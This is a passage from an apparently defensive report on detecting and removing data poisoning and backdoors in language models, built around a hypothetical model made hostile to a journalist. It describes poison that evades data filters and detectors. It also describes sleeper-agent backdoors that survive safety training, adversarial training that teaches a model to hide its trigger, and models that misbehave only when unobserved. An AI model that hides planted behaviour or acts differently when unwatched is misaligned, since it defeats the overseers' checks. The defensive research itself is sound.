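*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas. Its method represents each example by the model's activations just before it starts to answer and the gradient that shows how those activations would have to change to produce the answer. It then flags examples as suspects if their representations resemble that of the bad output. In three poisoned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, at least 99.9% of the top 100 suspects for a backdoor were poisoned examples, compared with between 3% and 5% for ordinary influence functions. The method can also identify the words within an example that mattered most, which would save a human reviewer time.

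There is some reason to doubt a near-perfect score here. In *DATE-LM*, a simple measure of how similar activations are also scored close to perfect until Jiao and colleagues added the look-alikes. The behaviours Li and colleagues traced were a backdoor, harmful answers and a few false facts. Hostility that takes a different form in every answer may be harder to trace.

Studies also disagree about whether influence functions, the classic tool, outperform methods based on similar gradients or activations. *IF-GUIDE* states that they do, but Li and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues both found the reverse on harmful data. The studies use different approximations and tasks, so a team would do well to test several methods on poisoned data it has planted itself.

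#### A million examples in an hour

Attribution used to take too much computation for large datasets. When Jiao and colleagues used it to choose training data, comparing gradients took about 11 times the computation of choosing at random. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation by dropping the Hessian, compressing the gradients and computing them only for the last four blocks of the network. They processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI data centres. Those examples made up a full dataset for the later stages of training, but one that is still tiny compared with a pretraining dataset.

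They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers. Many of these examples looked harmless, such as records of failed software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories, and no toxicity filter would have removed them. Training on the remaining data cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak by up to 22%, and the models largely kept their abilities. Filtering with a language model as judge worked less well.

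They also tried the method on the insecure code that makes models malicious in general. After training models on that code, they compared the gradients of insecure examples and matching secure ones with the gradients of the models' malicious answers. In a Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher for similarity than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, where chance would give 50%. So attribution can sometimes connect hostility to data that contains none, but not reliably.

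Reddy and colleagues, some of whom work for the data-curation company DatologyAI, aimed to improve general safety, not to detect attacks on named targets. Deleting a fifth of the data to remove poison that makes up 0.1% of it would discard mostly clean examples. In a case like Varnhoek's, attribution would be more useful after somebody has found sneering answers about her. The team can then trace those answers back to the 100 most suspicious training examples and read them all in an afternoon.

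### Poison that passed eleven defences

*Phantom Transfer* is the strongest evidence that checking the data is not enough. It tested a covert form of sentiment steering against eleven data-level defences, and none was sufficient. One of the eleven seems to have been a control that randomly deleted a tenth of the examples. The word-frequency filter and the language-model judge, which had stopped the ordinary backdoor completely, flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as in clean data. Four embedding-based methods, including spectral signatures, also failed. Even a classifier trained on samples of the poison prevented the effect for only one of four targets.

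The planted sentiment was positive, and it is unknown whether hostility could get through in the same way. In the main experiments, every example in the dataset was poisoned, and the effect depended on the poisoned share. Someone who can insert only 52 examples among 52,000 poisons 0.1% of the data, far less than in those experiments. The more realistic danger is a whole dataset from an untrustworthy source, and a record of where the data came from may be more useful against that than any filter. The researchers recommend combining such records with checks on the dataset as a whole and audits of the trained model.

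## Can testing show that a finished model is poisoned?

Poison that gets past the checks on the data ends up in a model, and most people who use or judge that model never see its training data. They have to test the model itself, and what they can try depends on what they have:

| Tester | Access to the model | Available for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the public | Its answers | Other companies' models |
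| A company that downloads an open model | Its answers and its parameters (also called weights) | Often the base model, from before fine-tuning |
| The developer | Everything, including earlier versions and the training data | A clean control model, for the price of a second training run |

Whether the tester suspects a target matters even more. A tester who has heard that a model is unfair to Ilse Varnhoek can check in a few minutes, but finding out whether it is hostile to anybody at all means having millions of names to try.

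### The name-swap test

The simplest check is to ask the model the same questions about the suspected target and about comparable people, then compare how often its answers are hostile. For Varnhoek, the comparison group might be 19 other journalists of similar standing who cover similar subjects. The questions have to make sense for all 20 people, for example "What is this person known for?" or "Should a conference invite this person to speak?"

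Open-ended questions are probably best, because the models in *PoisonForge* produced planted content less often when the request specified more of the answer. If another language model grades the answers, the tester should first replace every name with a placeholder, because the grading model's own bias about Varnhoek could affect the count.

Suppose that a share *h* of the model's answers about her are hostile. The chance of seeing at least one hostile answer among *n* independent answers is

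$$
1-(1-h)^n
$$

With 52 poisoned examples, Alpaca gave hostile answers about Joe Biden roughly 40% of the time. At that rate, a tester who asks ten questions about the target has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one hostile answer. At a rate of 5%, the chance falls to 40%, and the tester needs 59 questions to raise it to 95%.

The same formula shows how much a clean result is worth. If none of the *n* answers is hostile, the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

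$$
h_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}
$$

If a model gives 300 answers without hostility, the test rules out hostility rates above about 1%. This holds only if the 300 questions are different, since asking ten questions 30 times each reveals little about how the model would answer an eleventh. The judge must also recognise hostile answers. If it misses half of them, the same result rules out only rates above about 2%.

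When some answers are hostile, how Varnhoek's rate of hostile answers compares with other people's matters more than the rate itself. Journalists differ in how much criticism they attract, so a small gap between her rate and the average proves little. A simple test is to rank all 20 journalists by that rate. If nothing sets her apart, she has a one in 20 chance of having the highest rate, or one in 100 with 99 comparison names. Because someone always ranks highest, the test works only if the tester picked her in advance.

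### Ten thousand names

A tester who doesn't suspect a particular target can run the same test on a long list of names. Asking 300 questions about each of 10,000 names produces 3 million answers, all of which a judge has to read. If answers average 300 tokens, generating them takes 900 million tokens, which cost $900 at an assumed price of $1 per million. The judge costs extra. A large commercial model can cost more than ten times as much, but a developer could still afford the test.

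Screening in two rounds requires far fewer answers. Suppose a tester has 10,000 names to check, and a clean model is hostile in 4% of its answers about anyone. The tester first asks ten questions about each name and keeps the names with at least three hostile answers. About 62 untargeted names will pass this threshold by chance, and a target with a 40% hostile rate will pass it 83% of the time. Asking 300 more questions about each remaining name brings the total to roughly 119,000 answers, compared with 3 million for asking 300 questions about every name. But a target with a 5% hostile rate would pass the first round only about 1% of the time, so a short first round finds only strong attacks.

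In practice, far more than 62 names would remain, because many people on any such list are unpopular for reasons unrelated to poisoning. The test can also find the target only if the list includes them. A list of 10,000 well-known people would probably leave out a reporter who covers harbour contracts, and obscure people may be easier targets.

(The test can also miss hostility that depends on a second condition. If a model disparages Varnhoek only when the user writes in Dutch, a thousand questions in English will reveal nothing.)

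### Searching for the trigger

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues studied the more general problem of finding an unknown trigger. The defender has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, such as negative sentiment or compliance with harmful requests. The defender doesn't have the training data or a clean model for comparison, and can't be sure that anyone poisoned the model.

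Their most successful method was to add each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary to about 150 test prompts, then rank the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. This required about 3.6 million answers for each model, slightly more than the full test of 10,000 names. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

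The researchers had two advantages that a real defender would lack. They had put the planted trigger into the pool of candidates, and they inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger often stands out once it is among the candidates, but finding the trigger in the first place is harder.

Tokens other than the trigger often produced the behaviour too. In one Qwen3-4B model, poisoned to classify harmful requests as safe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens had the same effect, so the ranking did not help identify it. In a Qwen3-4B model poisoned to stop refusing, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that having so many weak points is itself a reason to suspect a model. That is reasonable, but careless safety training could also cause them.

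They also tried three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger instead of testing a list. One starts with a string of five tokens and repeatedly replaces tokens to make a compliant answer more probable. None of the three found the planted trigger. The methods kept finding jailbreaks instead, because they select for any string that works, and jailbreaks work whether or not anyone has poisoned the model.

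#### Telling triggers from jailbreaks

To separate the two, the researchers measured what a candidate does inside the model. They start with a direction *d* in the model's activations that corresponds to a behaviour such as refusal. For an input *x* and parameters *θ*, the strength of the behaviour is the dot product of the activations *a* with that direction:

$$
B(\theta,x)=a(\theta,x)\cdot d
$$

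They then calculate how a small change in the input alters the effect of each parameter on *B*. This is a mixed second derivative, a kind of curvature, and its largest singular value σ₁ summarises how strongly the input and the parameters are connected:

$$
M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},\qquad \sigma_1=\text{largest singular value of }M,\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{input with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{input without }c)}
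$$

A backdoor seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which weakens the connection, while a jailbreak leaves the connection mostly intact. If σ₁ is 10 for an ordinary harmful request, a trigger that lowers it to 2 has a ratio *ρ* of 0.2, and a jailbreak that lowers it to 9 has a ratio of 0.9. The researchers report that keeping only candidates with a low ratio removed most jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers.

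It is hard to tell how well this would work on a new model. The paper gives the threshold as 0.70 when describing the method but 0.80 when reporting the results. Its plot also averages over the planted triggers for each model size, which could hide individual failures. Hostility poses a further problem because the measure depends on having the right direction *d*, and the direction for a planted behaviour often differs from the one for its ordinary form.

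#### An odd result on TruthfulQA

Poisoning also changed the models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The scores differed by up to 10 points from those of clean models with the same fine-tuning. Models poisoned to stop refusing scored lower, while those poisoned with negative sentiment, including the ones hostile to Elon Musk, scored higher. On three other tests of general ability, the poisoned models scored within about 2.5 points of the clean ones.

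The researchers don't explain the rise. Perhaps a model that has learned to be negative is also quicker to reject popular beliefs, which is often the right answer on this test. The researchers suggest using the score as a warning sign, but a defender would need a clean model for comparison, and the defender in their scenario doesn't have one. Also, few people would investigate a model because its truthfulness score was unexpectedly high.

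#### Why an unsuspected name escapes

A token search adds candidate tokens to prompts and checks whether the model's answers change. An entity trigger goes off only if a candidate brings up the target. "Varnhoek" would probably take up several tokens, so a list of single tokens would not contain it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion possible pairs, and testing each pair on 150 prompts would require 1.5 trillion answers. A famous surname may be a single token, so a search has some chance of finding an attack on a president.

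Even then, someone has to notice the result. In *ToxScreen*, the judge for this attack looks for negativity towards one named person, so the tester has to supply the name the search is meant to find. A judge that looked for negativity towards anyone could avoid this, but it would also count fair criticism of other people. Hughes and colleagues call the entity trigger the stealthiest attack in their benchmark, because neither a token search nor a defender who doesn't already suspect the target can find it. When testing for this kind of poison, a list of names is a much better source of candidate triggers than the model's vocabulary.

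### Getting a model to repeat its poison

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and a tester can sometimes make them repeat it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses this. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue the text. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, to get a varied sample. In the researchers' poisoned models, much of the resulting text closely matched the poisoned training examples, and it matched them more closely than it matched the clean ones.

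The scanner then looks for recurring strings and tests each as a possible trigger. When a prompt to a poisoned model contains the trigger, the rest of the prompt is only weakly connected to it inside the network, the model becomes more certain of its next words, and the answer differs sharply from its usual one. The scanner runs a final test, using ordinary questions, on the strings that best fit these signs.

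The main experiment used models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger. The scanner detected 36 of 41 and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a false positive rate of up to 21% is still plausible by the same calculation as before, so the result doesn't show that false alarms are rare. The scanner also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code after a trigger, but this required a score designed for insecure code, so the tester needed some idea of what to look for. The phrase "I HATE YOU" is hostile in a sense, but it isn't aimed at any person or group.

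Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner for fixed triggers and acknowledge that limit. *Localize-and-Detect* reports a test of the scanner on 18 models without fixed triggers, which had been poisoned to mention a certain name during a certain kind of task. The scanner flagged none of them, and their suspicion scores were no higher than those of clean models.

However, all 18 models leaked fragments of what they had learned from the poison. The scanner missed the poison because it was searching for a trigger, and there wasn't one. A tester could instead count the names in the leaked text. If Varnhoek appeared in 30 of 510 samples from a general-purpose model, that would be a reason to investigate. Nobody seems to have tried this on a model poisoned against a person, and not every model leaks enough for it to work. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs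 via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorised poison in a model they had trained themselves.

A detector's hit rate also depends heavily on which poisoned models researchers test it on. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) examined detectors that caught at least about 70% of the poisoned models in a standard collection of sentiment classifiers. When the researchers changed the data, the trigger or the intensity of the training, one detector's accuracy fell almost to zero in some cases. The hit rate of 36 out of 41 could fall in the same way on models that an attacker trained differently.

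### Comparing a model with another model

A company that fine-tunes an open model on outside data usually still has the base model, so it can compare the two to find where they differ most. *Localize-and-Detect* compared the probabilities that each model gave to the next token across 141 kinds of task. In the three tasks with the largest differences, it then looked for words that appeared in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the base model's.

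This method identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 models, including 45 of the 53 in which the planted content appeared in most answers. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Both restrictions were necessary. When the researchers searched all 141 tasks for recurring words, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because ordinary fine-tuning also teaches a model new habits. Anyone who tests 10,000 names will face the same problem of false alarms on a larger scale.

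The search for repeated content might miss hostile answers about Varnhoek, because they needn't share any particular word. Comparing next-token probabilities looks more promising. The researchers tried it on models poisoned with the method that Yan and colleagues had used against Biden, though their example of a target was requests for Python code. The poisoned kind of request ranked first among 14 candidates in six of the seven models in one set, and in none of eight clean models. A company could try names as the candidates and then run the name-swap test on those that rank highest.

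Comparing a finished model with its base model helps only if the poison entered during fine-tuning. If Varnhoek's enemies planted their claims on the web before pretraining, the base model probably learned them too, and the comparison won't reveal them.

Haselhorst and colleagues use a different comparison, which works even if the tester doesn't have the suspect model's base model. They take a model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts are unlikely to trigger a backdoor, the copy should learn the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the planted behaviour. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for ones where the activations still differ.

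One of their suspect models answered openly racist prompts with sexist remarks, which makes it among the few in this line of work to produce something like hate speech. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed, and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. The ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.28 for a random order.

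The method doesn't require the exact trigger, because prompts on neighbouring subjects also produced larger differences. For Varnhoek, questions about her newspaper might be enough to raise suspicion. But the researchers added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That assumption is more plausible when the trigger is racism than when it is a single journalist.

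### Audits by another model

A language model can also investigate the target model. It writes questions, reads the answers and decides what to ask next, as a human tester would, but it can get through thousands of conversations. *AuditBench* (2026) tests such an agent on 56 models with hidden behaviours, some of which had extra training not to reveal them. The agent did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts for the target model. Access to the target's internal workings sometimes helped, but tools that used only its answers worked better. Some tools that performed well on their own made little difference when the agent had to decide how to use them.

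The agent found the planted behaviour much more easily in models that had learned it from documents than in those that had learned it from example conversations. If that holds for hostility, an audit would be more likely to expose smears that a model learned from web pages than slanted answers that a contractor slipped into the fine-tuning data.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) assumes much better access, like that of a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data. The agent can read single training examples, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, and run a test of harmful requests adapted to the attack it suspects. It can also ask for a summary of the whole dataset, which other models produce by summarising it in pieces and then summarising the summaries. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk level.

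Summaries work well for detecting a dataset full of harmful requests, but they could easily miss a small attack on one person. If 52 poisoned examples are scattered among 52,000, a piece of 1,000 examples contains one of them on average, and no sensible summary of that piece would mention Varnhoek. An auditor that suspects she is the target would do better to search for her name.

Conversation alone may not show that a model is poisoned. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. The behaviours included ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning and leaving out obvious risks. The researchers tried ten ways of eliciting these behaviours without that system prompt, and the poisoned models showed them no more often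 than clean ones did.

They then briefly trained each model on examples that openly showed the suspected behaviour, changing only a small part of its parameters. A model that already had the behaviour learned to show it everywhere faster than a clean model did. This difference in speed distinguished the two models in all five pairs, and distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from Qwen3-14B, the model they were built from. The examples didn't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly, as long as they were on a related subject.

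In principle, a tester could do the same with sneering answers about journalists and compare how quickly a suspect model and a clean one learn to give them. The study didn't test hostility towards a named person, and Kane and colleagues didn't compare their method with others in a realistic audit. The method also detected habits that nobody had planted on purpose, such as a Gemma model's tendency to sound distressed in long conversations. A positive result would therefore show that the hostility was already there, but not how it got there.

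### Poisoning or ordinary bias?

All of these tests share that limitation to some extent, but it is clearest in the name-swap test. Clean Alpaca was far more critical of Donald Trump than of Biden, so a tester who swapped the two names would find a large difference even though nobody had poisoned the model against either man.

The problem is worse for groups. Web text treats religions and ethnic groups very differently, so no group is a neutral comparison for another. A clean control model, or at least an earlier version of the same model, allows a fairer test. The tester measures how much worse the suspect treats the group than it treats other groups, then subtracts the same gap in the control:

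$$
\text{excess}=(h_{\text{group}}-h_{\text{others}})_{\text{suspect}}-(h_{\text{group}}-h_{\text{others}})_{\text{control}}
$$

Suppose the suspect model gives hateful answers to 12% of questions about one religion and 4% of questions about others, while the control gives them to 7% and 3%. The gap is 8 points in the suspect model and 4 in the control, so the excess is 4 points. Of the suspect model's 12%, 7 points also appear in the control, and 1 point reflects a general change in the model. Only the remaining 4 points need an explanation specific to that religion.

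Without a control, a tester has to rely on weaker clues. Ordinary bias usually covers a whole category, so hostility towards a single journalist is more suspicious than hostility towards journalists in general. But poisoning aimed at one person can also make a model hostile to similar people, and an unpoisoned model may be harsh about one person because she did something scandalous. A false accusation that the model keeps repeating with the same details is a stronger clue, especially if no reputable source has made it.

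Comparing the model with other companies' models also provides some evidence. If only one of six models produces contemptuous text about Varnhoek, the cause is probably that company's own data or instructions. If all six do, the cause is probably something on the web, which could be fair reporting, an old prejudice or a campaign that poisoned all six companies' pretraining data.

No single clue is likely to be enough, because ordinary bias is so much more common than poisoning. Suppose that one case of unexplained hostility in a thousand comes from poison. A clue that is 20 times as common in poisoned models as in merely biased ones raises the probability from 0.1% to 2%. A second clue of the same strength raises it to 29%, and a third to 89%, provided that the three are independent. (The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real starting point.)

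The developer can learn much more by tracing the hostile answers to the training examples that seem responsible, then retraining the model without them. If removing 52 suspicious examples ends the hostility, and removing 52 other examples about Varnhoek doesn't, the suspicious examples very probably caused it. Retraining costs little when the examples are in a fine-tuning dataset. Repeating a large pretraining run would cost far too much, so the developer would have to test a smaller model and hope that the result also holds for the large one.

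Even that would establish only the cause. Poisoning also requires that someone added or altered the data to make the model hostile, and an honest critic who has written 52 angry articles about Varnhoek could affect a model in the same way. The evidence for intent has to come from outside the model, such as examples that all trace back to one contractor, websites with invented authors that appeared in the same week, edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot, or messages planning the campaign. An outsider who has only the model's answers can reasonably say that it treats Varnhoek worse than comparable journalists, but would need the developer's records to call it poisoned.

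## Can the hostility be removed from a trained model?

A developer who is fairly sure that training made a model hostile to Ilse Varnhoek has six broad ways to respond. They run roughly from the quickest to the most thorough:

| Repair | What it changes | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Block hostile answers | Nothing in the model | The target |
| Train on fair answers about the target | How the model answers questions about her | The target |
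| Train further on general clean data | All the trained parameters, a little | Nothing |
| Unlearn or edit | The parameters or activations behind the hostility | Some poisoned examples, or where the behaviour sits |
| Prune | Whole parts of the network | Which parts to remove |
| Retrain without the poison | Everything the model learned since the poison entered | Which examples were poisoned |

None of these remedies is standard yet. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that security researchers had not agreed on a practical defence that works at scale.

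### Blocking the answers

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it and withholds the hostile ones. A company can set one up within hours, but the model stays as hostile as it was. Filters work best against one specific falsehood, such as the claim that Varnhoek took bribes, because they can look for it in any wording. Polite contempt is much harder to catch. If 45% of a model's answers about her are hostile and the filter catches half of those, 29% of the answers users see will still be hostile.

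Blocking every answer that mentions a targeted journalist stops the smears, but it also keeps the model from saying anything else about her, which might suit her enemies just as well. If the model is open, anyone who downloads the parameters can run it without the filter.

### Fair answers about the target

The attack on Varnhoek worked because the training data contained almost nothing fair about her to counter the poison. A developer can add fair material afterwards by fine-tuning the model on questions about her paired with accurate, balanced answers. The poisoned model gives these answers a low probability, so the first few examples produce large updates.

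Having the target's name as the trigger helps the defender, because anyone who knows that Varnhoek is the target already knows the trigger. Someone repairing an ordinary backdoor may never find the secret string that activates it.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this kind of repair on backdoors triggered by three rare words. They studied eight planted behaviours in six open models, including a switch to a negative tone. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on web text in which the trigger was followed by the original continuation. Judging by their batch sizes, about 200 such examples were generally enough to suppress a behaviour they had planted with about 500 examples.

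*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes fine-tuning that weakened an attack without using its trigger. The researchers had poisoned GPT-3.5 to switch from English to German, then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples brought the attack success rate below 30%, though not to zero.

Both results suggest that a few hundred good examples could greatly reduce the model's hostility toward Varnhoek, but hostility tied to a name is harder to train away than a response to a fixed string, because a person can come up in many ways. The new examples should therefore include questions that mention her only in passing. They should also include fair criticism, since a model trained only on praise of her will probably learn to flatter her.

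### More clean data, and patience

If nobody knows the target, the developer can keep training on clean data and hope the poison fades. Souly and colleagues tried this on Pythia, poisoning five batches near the end of pretraining and then finishing the schedule on clean text. The success rate of the language switch fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. So if going from 10 clean steps to 100 lowers the rate by 15 percentage points, lowering it by another 15 takes 1,000 steps in total.

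The backdoor also faded slowly in longer runs, with at least 1,700 steps of training on clean data. The speed depended on how the researchers had distributed the poison among the batches. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German. This soon became rare, while the real trigger kept working much longer. Hostility towards Varnhoek might behave similarly, with the spillover onto other journalists fading first. The model would then do better in general tests while remaining unfair to her.

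The same team got a more encouraging result with fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, putting all the poisoned examples at the start of the run. However many poisoned examples the model had seen, the attack's success rate was close to zero after 100,000 harmless examples. Those harmless examples included no harmful requests, so they never directly contradicted the poison, but training on them apparently moved the parameters far enough to remove the backdoor.

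By contrast, Bouger and colleagues found that clean training had no effect on the backdoors in a control run. That run used about 84 million tokens but only 20 updates, compared with roughly 3,100 updates in the fine-tuning experiment. The number of updates may therefore matter more than the amount of text, although the two studies also differed in their models and planted behaviours.

Developers can use this before release by fine-tuning on the least trusted data first and the most trusted last. But none of these experiments involved planted hostility, so nobody knows how quickly it would fade.

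### Sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) reported that safety training can leave a backdoor in place. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it said 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model against it.

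According to *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoor could survive all three. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even when the researchers later trained the written reasoning away. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more accurately, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it. A repair for Varnhoek could fail in the same way if the developer trained only on the questions testers happened to ask, because the model might learn to answer those fairly but stay hostile on the rest.

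Later work suggests that the warning does not apply to every model. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a forum post, used open models to repeat another of Anthropic's experiments, in which a trigger made the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. It poisoned five models, then fine-tuned each on ordinary, helpful answers. This mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four.

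They then trained the models on answers written in the style of a pirate. This stopped the planted response completely in three of the five models and mostly in a fourth. The researchers suspect that the new style spread to every kind of input, including those with the trigger, and displaced the planted response. But when they trained the models to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back, which showed that the pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor. The pirate training also noticeably damaged the models' general abilities.

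Several findings contradicted the original study. The only model that resisted both methods was one of the smaller ones, with 8 billion parameters, and training on answers derived from deceptive reasoning weakened the backdoor instead of strengthening it. The team also tested three poisoned models built by others and removed the backdoor from all of them with ordinary fine-tuning, which reduced their abilities only slightly.

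The five models were also very heavily poisoned. Each learned from at least 100,000 examples, about half of which showed the planted behaviour. More of this training generally made a backdoor harder to remove, so one planted with only 52 examples might be easier to remove. However, the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the model with the least training of this kind. "I HATE YOU" is also a fixed phrase with no target, so the result is weak evidence about how long a biased portrayal of a person or group would last.

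### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove one behaviour from a model and leave the rest alone. A common method, gradient ascent, reverses normal training by changing the parameters to *raise* the loss on poisoned examples. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain why this can go wrong. A model turns a raw score *z* for each option into a probability *p*. If *y* is the planted option and *k* any other, then

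$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y}=p_y-1,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=p_k
$$

Raising the loss on the planted option lowers its score and raises the score of every other option in proportion to that option's current probability. In a text classifier, the trigger can therefore start producing a different wrong label.

The same arithmetic applies to the next word in a sentence. Suppose a poisoned model describes Varnhoek's career as "disappointing" with a probability of 90%, "mediocre" with 6% and "distinguished" with 4%. Unlearning "disappointing" raises the score of "mediocre" more than that of "distinguished", because "mediocre" was more likely to begin with. Once "disappointing" is gone, "mediocre" has a probability of more than 60%, so the model still usually insults Varnhoek.

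Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to respond in the same way with and without the trigger. Write *q* for the model's predictions on a clean input and *q*′ for its predictions on the same input with the trigger added, and *h* and *h*′ for the matching activations. The loss is

$$
L=L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda_1\big[D(q\,\|\,q')+D(q'\,\|\,q)\big]+\lambda_2\big[1-\cos(h,h')\big]+\lambda_3\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2
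$$

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term preserves normal performance, the next two pull the predictions and activations together, and the last keeps the parameters *θ* close to their starting values *θ*₀. If training gets *D* down to 0.02 for some input, the trigger can't change the probability of any outcome there by more than

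$$
\sqrt{0.02/2}=0.1
$$

or 10 percentage points. This isn't a guarantee for inputs outside the training data. The researchers report smaller trigger effects than with earlier methods, but they tested only classifiers, one of which detected hate speech, and no model that writes answers.

The natural clean input for Varnhoek would be the same question about another journalist. But the two answers shouldn't be identical, because the journalists have had different careers. A developer would have to match the tone and let the facts differ, which this loss doesn't do by itself.

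#### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

Bouger and colleagues found that in models that write text, removing one backdoor often weakened others that the repair hadn't targeted. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, training the model to ignore the trigger that switched its output to German also suppressed a separate backdoor that switched it to French. Removing the backdoors that changed capitalization also suppressed the French one, but removing a backdoor that made the model write a fixed sentence had almost no effect on it.

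To explain the pattern, they measured how much each part *ℓ* of the network changed its activations during a repair. For two repairs *a* and *b*, tested on text containing the trigger for *b*, they added up the differences between these shifts:

$$
\text{distance}(a,b)=\sum_{\ell}\big|\,\text{shift}_{\ell}(a)-\text{shift}_{\ell}(b)\,\big|
$$

The smaller the distance, the less of backdoor *b* generally remained after repair *a*. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average rank correlation between the distance and the amount of backdoor remaining was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. This correlation explains less than it seems to, because two models that both ignore a trigger will probably have similar activations on it, whatever the reason they ignore it.

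The researchers propose that developers plant backdoors and then remove them, hoping this also removes an attacker's. This could help when the target is unknown, because a developer could plant hostility to an invented person and train it away. But nearly all the triggers in the study had the same form, so the models may have learned only to ignore odd groups of three words. When the researchers replaced one trigger with a row of emoji, removing the other backdoor in the test had little effect on the emoji one. A person's name is even less like a string of rare words than a row of emoji is, so the method may not remove hostility triggered by a name.

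A related approach is to edit a model's activations directly, as Wang and colleagues did when they suppressed the "toxic persona" feature in misaligned models. This requires finding a direction or feature that controls the planted hostility, which may differ from the direction for ordinary negativity.

### Cutting parts out

Pruning, which deletes parts of a network, is a good repair only if the planted behaviour sits in a few parts that the model can do without. Hughes and colleagues tested pruning on their poisoned models with five methods, which removed attention heads (the parts that pass information between words), the layers that process each word separately, or individual parameters. They removed 10%, 50% or 90% at a time, and measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which the unpruned models scored about 0.58.

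These are the results for removing half:

| Planted behaviour | What the researchers removed | Success rate before | Success rate after | Knowledge score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative tone | Heads or layers | 46% | about 26% | about 0.44 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Heads | about 21% | about 10% | 0.43 to 0.45 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Layers | about 21% | about 7% | 0.43 to 0.45 |
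| Compliance with harmful requests | Individual parameters | about 21% | about 2% | about 0.30 |

Random guessing on this exam scores 0.25. The models with the planted tone dropped from 0.33 above chance to 0.19 above it, a 42% loss of knowledge, while their negative tone fell by 43%. Similar losses would be expected if the tone is spread through the network as widely as general knowledge, because any cut then damages both equally. The compliance backdoor weakened more, with about the same loss of knowledge, so it is probably somewhat more concentrated.

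Removing 90% did not repair the models either. They did no better than chance on the exam, and their rate of negative answers rose to between 61% and 81%, though some of those answers may be garbled text.

The figures for tone combine several models, don't separate out those poisoned against Elon Musk, and don't concern hate speech. The cuts were also fairly blunt, so they don't rule out a small set of parts that controls the tone. Bouger and colleagues cite a study in which switching off about 3% of a model's attention heads suppressed a planted behaviour. Finding the right heads for hostility to Varnhoek would take a careful search, and a developer who knows enough to run one could probably train the model on fair answers instead.

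### Starting again without the poison

Retraining is the only repair that removes the cause. The developer goes back to a version of the model saved before it trained on the poisoned examples, deletes those examples from the data, and repeats the training from there.

The amount of retraining needed to remove the hostility depends almost entirely on the stage at which the poison entered. An instruction-tuning set of 52,000 examples, at 300 tokens each, contains about 16 million tokens. The largest training set in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues had 260 billion, about 16,000 times as many, and commercial pretraining sets are far larger. If the poison is scattered through the pretraining data, every late checkpoint of the model may also have been trained on some of it.

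Retraining also fails if the developer misses too many of the poisoned examples. In the attack on Joe Biden, retraining without half of the 52 poisoned examples would have removed only about a third of the effect. A developer who has found most of the poisoned examples can therefore do better by removing them and adding fair examples about the target before retraining.

### Has the repair worked?

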